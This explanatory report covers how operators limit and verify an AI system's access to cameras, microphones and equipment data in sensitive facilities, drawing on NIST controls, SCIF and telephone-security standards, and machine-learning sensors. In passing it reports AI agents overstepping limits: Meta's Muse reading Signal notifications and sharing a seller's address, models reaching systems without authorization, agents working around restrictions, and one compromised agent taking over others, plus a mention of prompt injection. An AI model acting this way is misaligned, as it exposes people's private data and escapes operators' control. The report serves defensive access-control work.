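# Limiting an AI system's access to sensors and data feeds in sensitive facilities, and verifying the limit

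## What does it mean for an AI system to have access to a sensor?

Military bases, nuclear plants, hospitals and secure meeting rooms contain many cameras, microphones and instruments that report the state of equipment. More and more of these sites run AI systems that use those sensors, for instance to warn of smoke or predict when a pump will fail. A limit on access prevents the AI system from receiving some of this information, either permanently or for a set period. Verifying the limit means getting evidence, beyond the access setting itself, that the system does not receive the information.

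Some limits keep a device out of the building. *Some places have already banned AI glasses* (Parvez, 2026) lists courtrooms, schools and theaters among the places that bar them. On October 5, 2026, Norway's government proposed a temporary ban that would also cover doctors' offices, according to PYMNTS's *Governments Draw the Line on Where AI Glasses Can Go*. A ban doesn't work where the site needs both the sensor and the AI system. There, the operator (the organisation that runs the facility and sets the limit) has to control what passes between the two.

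Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 computer security paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines access as "the ability to make use of information stored in a computer system". Because this definition depends on use, an AI system can have access to a camera without being directly connected to it. A path is any route, direct or through other programs, by which information from a sensor reaches the AI system. A feed is a continuing flow of data from a sensor or from equipment, live or recorded. A reader is any program, device or service that receives a feed or something made from it.

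### The control room

In a simple example, a control room has one camera and one ceiling microphone, and two systems receive the feeds. The guards' recorder stores the picture and shows it on their screens. An AI safety monitor raises an alarm if it detects smoke, a fall or a person too close to dangerous equipment. The monitor's vendor runs part of it in its own data centre.

At two o'clock the site's managers hold a confidential meeting in the room. Until they leave, the AI monitor must not receive video or audio from the room. The guards must still be able to watch the video, so the operator cannot just unplug the camera.

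### From the sensor to the model

The camera's image sensor and the microphone produce electrical signals. A converter measures those signals many times a second and turns them into numbers, which are the raw data (video frames or sound samples). A driver, the software that operates the hardware, passes the numbers to other programs on the same device. A stream server sends them over the network, often to several readers at once. From there they may go to a recorder, which stores them, or to a broker, which passes on to each reader only what the operator allows.

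The AI system can take its input at any of these points. It may then send this input, or results computed from it, to the vendor's storage, and the vendor may train later models on that data. Equipment data follow a similar route, from instruments through controllers to a plant-wide data store and on to the business network. Language models typically run on the business network, according to CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies.

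Operators can overlook AI that runs near the start of this chain, inside the camera itself. Tom's Hardware's *FCC issues first bans under new chip-level rule* reports that American regulators barred a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter from sale because of the chip inside them. That chip combines video encoding and networking with an AI processor, and its data sheet advertises the detection of faces, human figures, pets and parcels. A camera built this way can analyze frames before they reach a stream server or recorder, so a switch at the recorder would not stop the analysis.

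The people in the data are just as easy to overlook, because they may have no dealings with the vendor. Ireland's data protection regulator got the social network X to stop training AI on third parties' data that its agent had gathered, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal*. The data included, for example, holiday photographs sent to a friend who had connected the agent. The managers in the control room are in much the same position as the people in those photographs.

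### Five kinds of access

A program can be allowed to switch on a sensor without receiving any of its data. For example, an AI monitor that can turn on a ceiling microphone but cannot receive its audio could still cause the guards' recorder to store a conversation that nobody meant to keep.

Most people take access to mean reading raw data, where the AI system gets the video frames or the sound. An AI system can also read derived data, which a program computes from the raw data, such as a transcript, an alert or a head count. A transcript contains nearly everything that matters about a confidential meeting, even though derived data are smaller and seem more harmless than raw data.

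Searching the archive differs from both because it gives access to events after they happen. If the operator closes the live feed during a meeting from two until three but leaves the recording open to queries, the AI monitor can still retrieve the meeting at four. Video systems now come with archive search. Biometric Update's *Spanish regulator urges safeguards for municipal AI-powered video surveillance projects* describes a town's plan to add 38 cameras to a 124-camera system. The system's AI functions would detect people and vehicles, classify their appearance, generate descriptive data and search recordings from multiple cameras for a person with chosen attributes.

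Finally, an AI system can receive the information from another program that had good reason to hold it. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) describes an example from November 2026 involving Muse, Meta's AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's devices and accounts). Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she was certain she had given it no access to other apps. Reuters journalists then reproduced the behaviour with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, according to *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* in The Straits Times.

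IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* reports that Muse took the text of Signal messages from notifications on Android phones and used accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac, while iPhones blocked the same requests. The tests found no break in Signal's encryption. Accounts differ on who gave the permission. One Meta employee found notification access on by default, but Meta's spokesperson said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant, and Google said that Android users must grant notification access deliberately. Either way, the permission covered notifications in general, so a user who checked the list of connected apps would not have found Signal there.

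The same path can exist in the control room. Suppose the guards' recorder writes a line in a shared incident log whenever it detects raised voices, and the AI monitor reads the log. The AI monitor then gets information about the managers' quarrel, even though it has no connection to the microphone during the meeting.

### What "the AI cannot see this" may mean

When an operator or vendor says that the AI cannot see something, they may be making any of four claims. Each is broader than the one before it and takes more evidence to establish.

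| Claim | What it asserts in the control room | How it could turn out false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Configured off | A setting, permission or rule denies the AI monitor both feeds. | The setting covers the camera and leaves out the microphone. |
| 2. Nothing is delivered | No data from the camera or microphone cross the AI monitor's connection to the stream server during the meeting. | The AI monitor opened its stream before the meeting, and the stream keeps running. |
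| 3. Nothing delivered is read | The AI monitor opens no material from the meeting, raw or derived, whichever way it arrives and however late. | The recorder copies the day's video into an archive, and the AI monitor indexes it overnight. |
| 4. Nothing captured influences the output | Whatever the two sensors captured, the AI monitor's output would be the same. | A guard sees a scuffle on the screen and locks a door, and the AI monitor reports the lock. |

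"Nothing delivered is read" has its place in this order because it differs in scope from a claim about delivery, even though a system that receives nothing has nothing to read. A claim about delivery concerns a particular connection during a particular hour, while a claim about reading has to cover every copy of the meeting that the AI monitor could ever open, including copies that reach it through other programs. Vendors also rely on the claim about reading when data do arrive and they promise that the software discards them unopened.

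A setting is the easiest of these things to inspect, but it is the weakest evidence of what a system can access. In *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, Haslam (2026) reported that Muse mentioned confidential messages to a reporter who had not given it access to them, although Meta says the agent leaves alone whatever the user tells it to ignore. The cause was unclear. The setting may have failed, or the messages may have come by a path it never covered, which makes little difference to the person whose messages they were. Sometimes even the setting is uncertain. In another Spanish project that Biometric Update covered, the regulator could not tell from the town's documents whether the face recognition functions would be active.

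The no-influence claim has an exact form. Let *x* be what the two sensors captured during the meeting, let *e* be all the circumstances that do not depend on those sensors, and let *O* be everything the AI system writes, sends or stores, then or later. The claim holds if

P(*O* | *x*, *e*) = P(*O* | *x*′, *e*)

for any two possible captures *x* and *x*′. In words, a quiet budget review and a shouting match would leave the AI system equally likely to produce any given output. (The formula uses probabilities because many models give varying answers to the same input.) The claim concerns only these two sensors. A log of door badges belongs to *e*, and may still reveal that a meeting took place.

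Requiring that nothing the camera captures influence the AI system's output is a very demanding standard, perhaps more demanding than an operator would want. If a guard sees a fire on the screen and sets off the alarm, the AI monitor ought to respond, but then something the camera captured has influenced its output. An operator who sets this standard therefore has to say which influences are acceptable. Showing that the feed has no influence also doesn't show that the system never reads it. A system could process video of the whole meeting and still pass the influence test if it stored nothing and its output was unaffected, but few of the managers would be content with that.

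Output is also hard to interpret. One Meta employee received two bank balances from Muse, exact to the cent, though he had never discussed banking with it. Meta attributed many such messages to hallucination, in which a model invents plausible details, and Reuters could not determine whether the figures belonged to other users or to nobody, IBTimes UK reported. Similarly, if the AI monitor mentions six people in the control room, it may have counted them or made them up. It may also have the recording without mentioning anyone.

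### Why operators restrict access

The simplest reason to limit an AI system's access is confidentiality. The facility's managers do not want another system receiving sensor data, whatever it does with that data. Cloud processing adds to the concern because frames sent to a vendor's data centre leave the operator's control. People unknown to the operator may then be able to open them, and another country's law may apply.

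An operator can delete a sensor recording, but a model trained on it may still hold traces spread across its parameters, with no single place to erase them. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of this even for passing measurements such as voltage or pressure, which a model may keep in statistical form long after the plant has stopped needing them. The limit therefore has to apply before training, because a later promise to stop using the data does not remove what the model has already learned.

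Operators also have to consider intruders, because anyone who takes over the AI monitor gains access to its camera and microphone. An AI system that follows instructions in ordinary language may follow instructions that an outsider has planted in its input, an attack known as prompt injection. A compromise can also spread between agents. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reported that on Google's AI platform one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project.

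An agent can go beyond its task without an intruder. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse gave a seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes more serious cases, in which OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all acknowledged that their models reached real computer systems without authorization during research or security tests. OpenAI's agents worked around their restrictions, while the other three companies blamed misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. An operator has to guard against both problems, so the limit must withstand a program that can work around restrictions, and someone must check that the limit is in place.

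### Least privilege and the reference monitor

The principle of least privilege dates from the 1970s and still shapes most answers to this question. In Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their original page, which Levchenko (2017) showed his computer security students in *CSE 127*, gives two reasons for the rule. Fewer privileges mean less damage from an accident or error, and fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. The second reason matters a good deal to an operator who must find out after a meeting which programs could have received the sensor's data. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a list of protective measures for AI systems, applies the rule by recommending that operators limit a model's access to the minimum necessary and restrict its reach into internal services and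 networks.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued on the same page that access should rest on permission rather than exclusion. Suppose the AI monitor in the control room receives the feeds at all times except when the room calendar shows a confidential meeting. If the calendar fails, the monitor keeps receiving the feeds and nobody notices. If the monitor instead receives the feeds only while it holds a current permission, the same failure cuts them off, and somebody soon complains. Saltzer and Schroeder also observed that normal use does not reveal unwanted access paths, because it does not include attempts to exploit them. Daily use of the AI monitor without problems therefore provides no evidence about what else it could reach.

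The rule that the system must check every access is hard to follow because programs often store an earlier approval to save time, and may keep using it after the permission has ended. Old permissions can also survive a change in the rules. Apple tightened its permission controls in a test version of macOS in November 2026, but said that permissions users had already granted would stay in force, IBTimes UK reported.

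The reference monitor is a gatekeeper built to do this checking. It comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the work of an expert panel that met over seven months. In the panel's design, every request a running program makes for data, for another program or for a device goes to the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper compares it with a list of what the user behind that program may have, and also checks that the request is of the right kind, such as reading as opposed to writing. The design has three requirements:

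- Nobody can tamper with the gatekeeper.
- Every request goes through it, including requests from the operating system itself.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test.

The last requirement came from experience. Operating systems of the time already ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and the panel saw no practical way to check every route through them. Attempted break-ins could not show that a system was secure either. Anderson pointed out that if a team of testers fails to get in, the system's security is still unknown, though every team the panel knew of had succeeded. If a gatekeeper is small enough to examine completely, reviewers can reason about everything it might do, beyond what it did in tests.

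A reference monitor, or gatekeeper, controls only the requests that pass through it. The panel warned of networks in which an untrustworthy computer collects classified data from other machines through requests that look legitimate. In the control room, a gatekeeper at the stream server can block the AI monitor and admit the guards' recorder, as the operator intends. But the recorder then holds the whole meeting, and the AI monitor can request a copy from it unless a gatekeeper also controls access to the recorder.

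## What do the rules for sensitive sites require?

Most rules for sensitive sites deal with devices, rooms or networks. Few mention an AI system that reads a sensor's data, so operators must work out how the older rules apply to one. The rules also require very different kinds of evidence. An operator can satisfy some of them with a setting, while a 1990 telephone standard sets a limit in microvolts.

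### The NIST controls for sensors

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, publishes a catalogue of security measures, or controls, titled *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Many entries contain blanks where each organisation fills in its own rooms, devices and exceptions.

NIST's control for sensors is SC-42. An organisation that applies it can ban devices with sensors from areas it names, ban people from switching on sensors remotely (apart from listed exceptions), or both. Either way, it must also show a chosen group of people when a sensor is in use. NIST wrote SC-42 mainly with phones and tablets in mind, because an adversary who covertly switches on a phone's positioning system can track its owner's movements.

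The control is less suited to fixed sensors. The camera in the control room, for example, stays on during the managers' meeting because the guards need the picture. An in-use light would stay lit throughout the meeting, so the managers could not tell from it whether the AI monitor was also receiving the video.

NIST addresses this problem more directly in the optional additions to SC-42, called enhancements. One enhancement has the operator verify that the system is configured to send sensor data only to authorised people or roles. NIST's reason is that data may go to the wrong recipient even when an authorised person switched the sensor on. But the operator checks only the configuration, so passing the check shows at most that the AI monitor is configured off.

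A further enhancement limits sensor data to authorised purposes. For this, NIST suggests staff training and, where an outside company holds the data, a contract. If the AI monitor's vendor stores data, the operator would then rely on a promise that it cannot check from the control room. NIST also recommends collecting less data to begin with, for instance by blurring or pixelating skin in the picture. A failure of the data-use policy does less harm if the sensor never collected the detail.

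SC-15 covers equipment for meetings, including cameras, microphones, networked whiteboards and conference software. Organisations must ban remote activation, again with listed exceptions, and must show the people physically present when the equipment is on. The enhancements go further:

- The operator provides a way to disconnect the equipment that is easy to use, since people tend to skip a tedious procedure. The disconnection may be physical or logical, which means that software does it.
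- The operator disables or removes the equipment in secure work areas.
- Online meetings show who is currently taking part.

A call's participant list would show an AI note-taker that joins under its own name, but not transcription software running on one participant's laptop.

NIST lets an operator choose between physical and logical measures in several places. In its control on ports and input devices (SC-41), NIST describes physical removal or disabling as the stronger action. It also rates separation by hardware above separation by software. An operator can therefore comply by using a software switch but have weaker protection than a physical measure would give.

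SC-42 and SC-15 mostly concern the sensor itself, so other controls have to cover what happens to the data afterwards. AC-4 governs which information may flow between systems, and some of its enhancements cover one-way flow and metadata. An enhancement to CA-3 covers transitive exchanges, where information passes through one connected system to another, as it would if the guards' recorder sent data to the AI monitor. For auditing, AU-2 and AU-3 cover which events a system records and what each record contains, AU-6 covers review of the records, and AU-9 covers their protection from tampering.

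NIST warns in SC-45 that systems with unsynchronised clocks may accept expired credentials, and that time-of-day restrictions depend on accurate clocks. If the control room's broker runs ten minutes slow, the AI monitor receives the first ten minutes of the meeting even if every setting is correct.

### Rooms for classified material

In the United States, the strictest rules on devices apply to sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where people read and discuss the most closely held intelligence. Special access program facilities are similar rooms for certain secret programmes. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) describes how builders shield these rooms to keep radio signals from escaping, especially around doorways, wiring, air conditioning and sprinklers. Fisher, who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, says the American private sector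 has over ten thousand secure areas of all kinds.

The governing rule is Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), first issued in 2010. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered all SCIFs and special access program facilities in the country to meet it by the end of 2028. Fisher reports that a compliant room costs several times as much as ordinary office space, and that most companies spent much of 2025 deciding which of their rooms to keep.

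The rules bar most personal electronics from these rooms. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) has a chapter on portable devices that can record, which covers prohibitions, levels of risk and approved use. The accrediting official, who certifies the room, decides many of the hard cases.

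A site may depart from a standard only if the alternative is verifiable and the official documents that it protects at least as well. Some items, such as certain combination locks, cannot be replaced with untested substitutes. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims to have built a product to SCIF standards may be inaccurate. If officials treated AI vendors the same way, they would give very little weight to a vendor's claim that its software ignores the microphone.

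Still, the evidence concerns the room. Radio shielding stops a hidden transmitter from sending a conversation out, but a device can still store the conversation until somebody carries the device out. Shielding also does not affect data that leave on an approved cable. An AI system on an authorised computer inside the room can receive sound from an authorised microphone without using radio. To prevent this, the operator needs to limit the system as well as build the room properly.

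### Telephones that must not pass room sound

Security officers faced a similar problem long ago with office telephones. A telephone has a microphone and a line that leaves the building, and people want one on their desks. It should stop carrying sound from the room when somebody hangs up, but some models did not, and others would carry sound after someone had tampered with the telephone, its line or its software.

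In *Introduction to Telephone Security* (1990), the US intelligence community's working group on telephone security (NTSWG) called a ban on telephones the only way to ensure absolute security, but impractical in a modern office. It accepted two alternatives without ranking them. A site could use an approved telephone with built-in protection, or it could isolate an ordinary telephone from the outside line. A disconnect device, for example, breaks the electrical connection whenever the telephone is hung up and restores it for a call.

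For telephones without such a device, the Telephone Security Group's *On-Hook Telephone Audio Security Performance Specification* (1990) sets out a test. (On-hook means hung up.) The group's founding members included the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency. Testers play sound at the telephone and treat the whole instrument as if it were a microphone. They measure the voltage on every wire that leaves it, and also between every pair of wires. If *V* is the measured voltage and *p* is the pressure of the sound, the telephone passes when

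*V* / *p* ≤ 0.5 microvolts per pascal

at all frequencies from 200 to 6,000 hertz, a range that takes in most of the sound of speech. At 60 decibels, roughly the level of conversation, the limit allows a hundred-millionth of a volt. Few instruments could measure that reliably, so testers normally use sound of 100 decibels or more, where the limit rises to one microvolt.

Because the whole telephone is treated as a microphone, testers don't need to know which part turns sound into an electrical signal. A ringer or loudspeaker can also do this, although nobody designed it to. The telephone must meet the standard without power, with power but no connection, and when connected and ready for use. It must still meet the standard when exposed to outside voltages, fields or commands. Only a person may put the telephone into use, and must do so by hand. The Telephone Security Group specifically ruled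 out voice activation.

The group made inspection part of the design because it recognised that somebody with enough access can always alter a telephone. Manufacturers had to leave no spare wires or needless enclosed spaces, and to arrange the parts so that an inspector could spot an addition. Every security function had to be open to physical inspection, electrical measurement or both, before or after installation. The design also had to ensure that no software change could make the telephone pass sound.

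This is an early case of authorities demanding proof that a device is inactive, and the proof is far stricter than a check of settings. An approved telephone stays silent because of how it is built, and an inspector can confirm this without trusting the maker or the telephone company. But the measurement was a test for manufacture and purchase, so installed telephones still had to be inspected to confirm that nobody had changed them.

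Networked telephones made the old worry more pressing, because a central server can control many of them. STIG Viewer (2017), a website that reproduces the US military's security configuration rules, lists the risk that such a server could, by mistake or covertly, switch on the microphone of a telephone that is hung up. Another entry requires telephones on unclassified lines inside a SCIF to be protected while hung up, with the speakerphone's microphone disabled or absent.

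Isolation also depends on where the equipment is. CNSS, the US committee that sets rules for national security systems, allows a computerised telephone exchange to provide the isolation only if the exchange, its wiring and the telephones concerned are all inside the protected space. By the same logic, an AI vendor's data centre is a poor place to run a filter that enforces a limit, because data from a meeting has already left the building when it reaches the filter.

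The voltage test would be hard to adapt to an AI system. A telephone that is hung up should not carry any room sound, so any trace of it counts as a fault. The AI monitor's network cable, however, carries legitimate traffic all day. An inspector would have to work out whether any of that traffic contained information from the meeting, which might take the form of a transcript or a head count, with no sound to measure. The principle of examining what leaves the device still applies.

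### Smart glasses on military bases

On January 9, 2026, the US Air Force updated its uniform regulation to prohibit anyone in uniform from wearing smart glasses with photo, video or AI capabilities. A spokesperson cited operational security as the reason, according to Task & Purpose's *Air Force bans smart glasses for troops in uniform*. Wearables and other electronic devices were already barred from classified spaces, but the new rule applies wherever a person is in uniform, including at the gate or in a clinic.

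Thayer (2026) announced in *Meta AI Glasses* that the commander of the 104th Fighter Wing, an Air National Guard unit in Massachusetts, had extended the ban to civilian staff and to service members out of uniform. Thayer, the wing's information protection chief, argues that glasses with always-on sensors may collect data even when the wearer believes recording is off, and that they then send data to outside servers for analysis or storage. At his base, this could expose conversations, access procedures and building layouts.

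Thayer's argument is weak where it relies on the common experience of discussing a product and then seeing it on social media, which he says is no coincidence. Advertisers have many other sources of information about people, so the experience does not show that a microphone was on. Meta says the glasses activate when they detect a wake phrase such as "Hey Meta". Some part of the device must process sound all the time to detect the phrase, but this does not mean that it keeps or sends the sound.

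The rest of the argument does not depend on the advertising story. A wearer who cannot tell whether the glasses are recording cannot assure anyone else that they are not. Thayer told Task & Purpose, "you don't know when it's recording or when it's compromised". To justify a ban, he only needs to show that nobody on the base can rule out secret recording, and that a mistake cannot be undone once the data are on somebody else's server.

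The Army has taken a different view of the same product. It plans to record 1,000 hours of vehicle maintenance through Meta glasses and use the recordings to train an AI system. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told soldiers in January 2026 that anyone might then put on the glasses and get step-by-step help with a repair, but that the Army was not yet sure it would work. The Army had already let Meta's staff into a training facility at Fort Lee, Virginia, in 2025, where they wore another model of glasses and recorded maintenance work, the workspace layout, and conditions such as lighting and noise.

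A base could reasonably ban private glasses and allow official ones for a particular job, because the Air Force fears unplanned recordings while the Army wants recordings of work it has chosen. But a model trained on the Army's recordings may retain traces of a document or face that happened to be in view, a problem the Air Force's ban avoids. Task & Purpose doesn't mention either service testing what the glasses send when they are supposed to be idle.

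The other services leave more to local commanders. The Navy prohibits sailors in uniform from using Bluetooth and hands-free devices unless their duties require them, and the Marine Corps lets commanders regulate any device that can store, record or transmit data. Outside the armed forces, restrictions spread during 2026. In August, Bell (2026) reported in *ICE agents can't wear Meta glasses while they work, official memo warns* that an official memo barred US Immigration and Customs Enforcement agents from wearing Meta glasses at work. By October, Kimery (2026) had described moves on three continents in *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns*. Norway's government proposed its temporary ban at about the same time. Some armed forces also keep connected cars off certain sites, because modern cars carry cameras and a permanent data link.

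All these bans require evidence that the device is not there. A guard who recognises the device can check for it at the gate without understanding the software or following the data. But this check covers only devices that people carry or drive in, not an AI system that already receives the site's own camera feeds.

### Sending equipment data out to the AI

A ban is less useful in industrial plants, because an AI system cannot predict when a pump will fail without data from the pump. Nine agencies from the US, Australia and five allied countries addressed this case in joint guidance for operators of operational technology, the computers and instruments that run physical equipment. The US National Security Agency announced the guidance on December 3, 2025 (NSA, 2025).

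The main advice on access is to push data out of the plant network. Otherwise, an AI system would typically hold a login to the plant's data store and fetch whatever it needs at any time. CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners prefer a design in which a computer on the plant's side starts the transfer. That computer might calculate a pump's average vibration every hour and send only that figure to a staging buffer, a holding area where the operator can audit what passes through. The AI system picks up the figure from there, so an intruder who takes over the AI system has no standing connection back into the plant.

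A broker is an accepted alternative, and the agencies recommend one-way transfer for data sent to the business network. They also advise operators to send the features or summaries that the AI system requires. This advice matters most for confidentiality, because one-way transfer does not limit which data are sent. A plant that sent every camera frame through a one-way connection would be well protected against commands from the AI system, but it would still disclose everything the cameras captured.

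The same distinction applies to nuclear plants. Regulatory Guide 5.71, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a layered network in which the most protected systems may send data outward but accept none from less protected layers. A one-way device can enforce this in hardware. This design shields the reactor's systems from anything an AI system on the business network might do, but the AI system can still receive readings. An operator who wants to keep some readings private must decide separately which ones to send out.

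Unlike the older rules, the December 2025 guidance treats the AI system as a separate reader of data. CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to log its inputs and outputs and to track what data leave, by machine and by identity. The logs should identify the AI system separately from people and ordinary machines. In the control room, the AI monitor would therefore need its own account, because if it shared the guards' account, the log wouldn't show whether a guard or the monitor had opened a recording.

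The agencies also list what operators should demand from vendors. Contracts should state what AI features a product contains, where the vendor stores data and what routes the data takes. Operators should ask whether the product can work on site without constant internet access, and should keep control over turning off its AI features. These questions are sensible for any site with cameras that may contain AI, but the answers come from the vendor. The guidance also recommends audits and security tests, but it is advice and sets no pass mark comparable to the telephone standard's half a microvolt per pascal.

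### Choosing between exclusion and limits

Exclusion is the better choice where a leak would do lasting damage and the site can manage without the device. Smart glasses left at the gate cannot record a meeting, whatever their software does. With a technical limit, the operator has to keep checking, because an update or a new connection can open a path that did not exist when the system was approved.

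However, exclusion has drawbacks that its supporters tend to overlook. NTSWG gave up on banning telephones because offices could not work without them, and a hospital or a power plant may come to depend on AI monitoring in the same way. A ban also works only if people obey it and guards can recognise banned devices, which gets harder as more ordinary products contain cameras and AI chips. Switching off a safety monitor also creates a danger, and CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to have a failsafe that returns the work to conventional automation or to people. Before the managers cut off the AI monitor, they would need an ordinary smoke detector or a guard watching the screen.

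The operator can make a different choice for each sensor in a room. The guards in the control room need the picture but can do without sound for an hour. The operator can therefore fit the ceiling microphone with a physical disconnect, as SC-15 allows, and an inspector can confirm that the wire is disconnected. The camera has to keep running, so the operator must restrict the AI monitor's access to it by technical means. None of these rules prescribes a test to show that the AI monitor received nothing from the camera.

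## How is a feed cut or narrowed before it reaches the AI?

An operator can stop information at the sensor, on the network or at the AI system itself. Stopping it near the sensor usually leaves fewer machines, programs and people to trust. The strongest method is to have no sensor in the room, and the weakest is to ask the AI not to look. But the strong methods are less selective. Taking the camera out of the control room would hide the managers' meeting from the guards as well as from the AI monitor.

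### Removing or disconnecting the sensor

If a room has no camera or microphone, the AI system gets no video or sound from it, and no software update can change that. The operator only has to trust the people who search the room, though they may miss a microphone in a conference telephone or a camera in a visitor's laptop.

Some sensors also turn out to be unnecessary. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. For example, an ordinary smoke detector, which can't record conversations, could take over one of the AI monitor's tasks.

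If a sensor has to stay in place, someone can disconnect its power or its signal wire. Without power, the sensor stops measuring unless it has a battery. Disconnecting the signal wire stops data from leaving by that wire, but the sensor may keep capturing. Many network cameras contain a memory card, and some recorders fetch the missing video as soon as the connection returns. If guards unplug only the network cable during a meeting, video of the meeting could still reach the archive after they plug it back in.

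The switch has to be mechanical, because if software operates it, anyone who controls the software can close the circuit again. With a mechanical switch, an inspector can look at the gap in the wire or test whether current crosses it. The inspector must also check for a second microphone or a radio in the same unit. Even after these checks, the operator has to trust whoever installed the switch and whoever can reach it during the meeting.

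People seem to prefer this kind of control. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many smart speaker owners unplug their speakers because they don't trust the mute button, even though unplugging is less convenient because the speaker has to restart afterwards. Some mute buttons do cut off the microphone completely, but nothing about the button shows how it works.

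This evidence concerns what makes people confident, and confidence can be misplaced even with a physical barrier. Do and colleagues mention the metal sleeves people buy to stop strangers from reading their contactless cards. Researchers found that these sleeves may not fully block the radio signal. Operators should therefore measure physical barriers too when their effect isn't visible.

### Covering the lens

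A shutter covers a camera's lens with something opaque. Nobody can open a hand-operated shutter over the network, and anyone in the room can see whether it is closed. The camera keeps running behind a closed shutter, so the AI monitor receives black frames and the connection log looks normal.

A camera shutter doesn't affect a microphone in the same housing. It also has to block near-infrared light, which some image sensors detect and some dark plastics let through. A motorised shutter loses much of the advantage of a manual one because software can open it.

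The main weakness of a shutter is that people forget to close it. Do and colleagues report that users often fail to cover a webcam again after a call, and favour controls that switch a sensor off when its owner stops using the device. They also assume that the attacker has no physical access, which is more realistic for a laptop at home than for a camera that cleaners and contractors pass every day. An operator who relies on a shutter has to trust everyone who enters the room. In the control room, a shutter would also block the guards' view, so it is the wrong tool for the managers' meeting.

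### The machine learning sensor

Often an AI system needs only one fact about a scene, and the operator wants to withhold the rest. Warden, Stewart and colleagues proposed a component for this in *Machine Learning Sensors* (2022). They objected to the usual design, in which a device's main processor runs the AI model alongside all its other software, because the other software can then read the raw data in memory. To rule out spying, an auditor has to examine every program on the device, including other companies' network software, and the next update may invalidate the audit.

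Their alternative puts the sensor, a small processor and the model into one sealed component. In a person detector, a tiny camera captures a frame and the processor runs the model on it. The processor keeps the voltage on an output pin high for as long as the model detects a person. The component's only other pins are for power and ground, so the rest of the system can read the result but has no wire for retrieving the image.

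The same design suits other sensors. A light switch could contain a microphone and a model that recognises only "on" and "off". A text reader could use a small camera to read the numerical display on old equipment and send out the number. In a plant, this would let an AI system follow a gauge without receiving pictures of people nearby.

Warden and colleagues add several rules to make the component easier to audit:

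- It has no network connection, and preferably uses a processor that has no radio.
- Nobody can update its software after installation.
- It offers as few settings as possible.
- The maker publishes a datasheet that states what data leave the component, how the model was trained and how well the sensor performs.

The ban on updates is the hardest rule to accept, because faults stay in the sensor for life and accuracy may fall as the surroundings change. Warden and colleagues accept these drawbacks because an update could turn the sensor into a recorder. They would still let a maker or customer adapt the model to a new task by loading new parameters, preferably during manufacture. New parameters could turn a detector of people into a detector of one particular person, so an auditor would have to treat them as seriously as new software.

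There are also practical objections. The extra processor adds cost to products where even a few cents matter, and it may use more power. One general model also has to work everywhere. A detector trained on side views of people may fail on a ceiling, where the images mostly show the tops of heads.

Two further problems matter more for secrecy. A careless or dishonest maker could advertise a microphone as isolated when the main processor can still reach it. Even a small output may also be sensitive. Warden and colleagues imagine a sensor that alerts repressive authorities when somebody nearby says "democracy" or "human rights". Its output could be a single bit, like the person detector's, so an operator has to examine what a sensor detects as well as how much data it outputs.

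### What has been built since

The first commercial attempt was the Person Sensor, a $10 module from Warden's new company, Useful Sensors, announced in October 2022 in *Launching Useful Sensors* (Warden, 2022). According to the company's developer guide, the module does not output the image and accepts no new firmware or models. But it reports much more than whether a person is present. It gives the position and size of up to four faces and whether each person is facing the sensor. It can also recognise up to eight people, whom it reports as numbers from 0 to 7.

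Face recognition is off by default, but the connected computer can switch it on by sending a command. An AI system that controls that computer can therefore make the sensor reveal more. According to the guide's text, the module forgets stored identities by default when it loses power, but the guide's table of settings gives the opposite default.

Version 2.0, which replaced the earlier board around December 2023, uses a different processor, the ESP32-S3, which its manufacturer sells as a Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip. The original proposal had recommended a chip without a radio so that an auditor could rule out networking at a glance. Version 2.0 may never transmit by radio, but an auditor has to examine the firmware or the antenna to check. Buyers also can no longer rely on a supply of new modules, since Core Electronics' *Person Sensor by Useful Sensors* lists the module as retired and a user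 on SparkFun's forum called it discontinued in March 2025.

*Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (Stewart, Warden and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source person detector that outputs one byte, a value from 0 to 255. The team tested it on just under 40 volunteers at distances of one, three and five metres and at several light levels. Lighting made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply between three and five metres. The detector was also slightly more accurate for men and for people with lighter skin. An operator who replaced a camera with this detector would need to place it close to the people it is meant to protect.

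Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the datasheet depends on the maker's honesty. No organisation certified such sensors in 2023, and their own detector had no security mechanisms because its processor was too small to support them.

Some hardware runs the model on the image sensor. *Exploiting In-Sensor Computing for Energy-Efficient Earth Observation* (2026) describes tests of Sony's IMX500, a 12.3-megapixel sensor with a built-in processor for neural networks. In the tests, the sensor sent out classifications and kept the images on the chip. The purpose was to save energy and bandwidth on satellites, so an operator who wants secrecy would have to check separately whether a command can make the chip send images.

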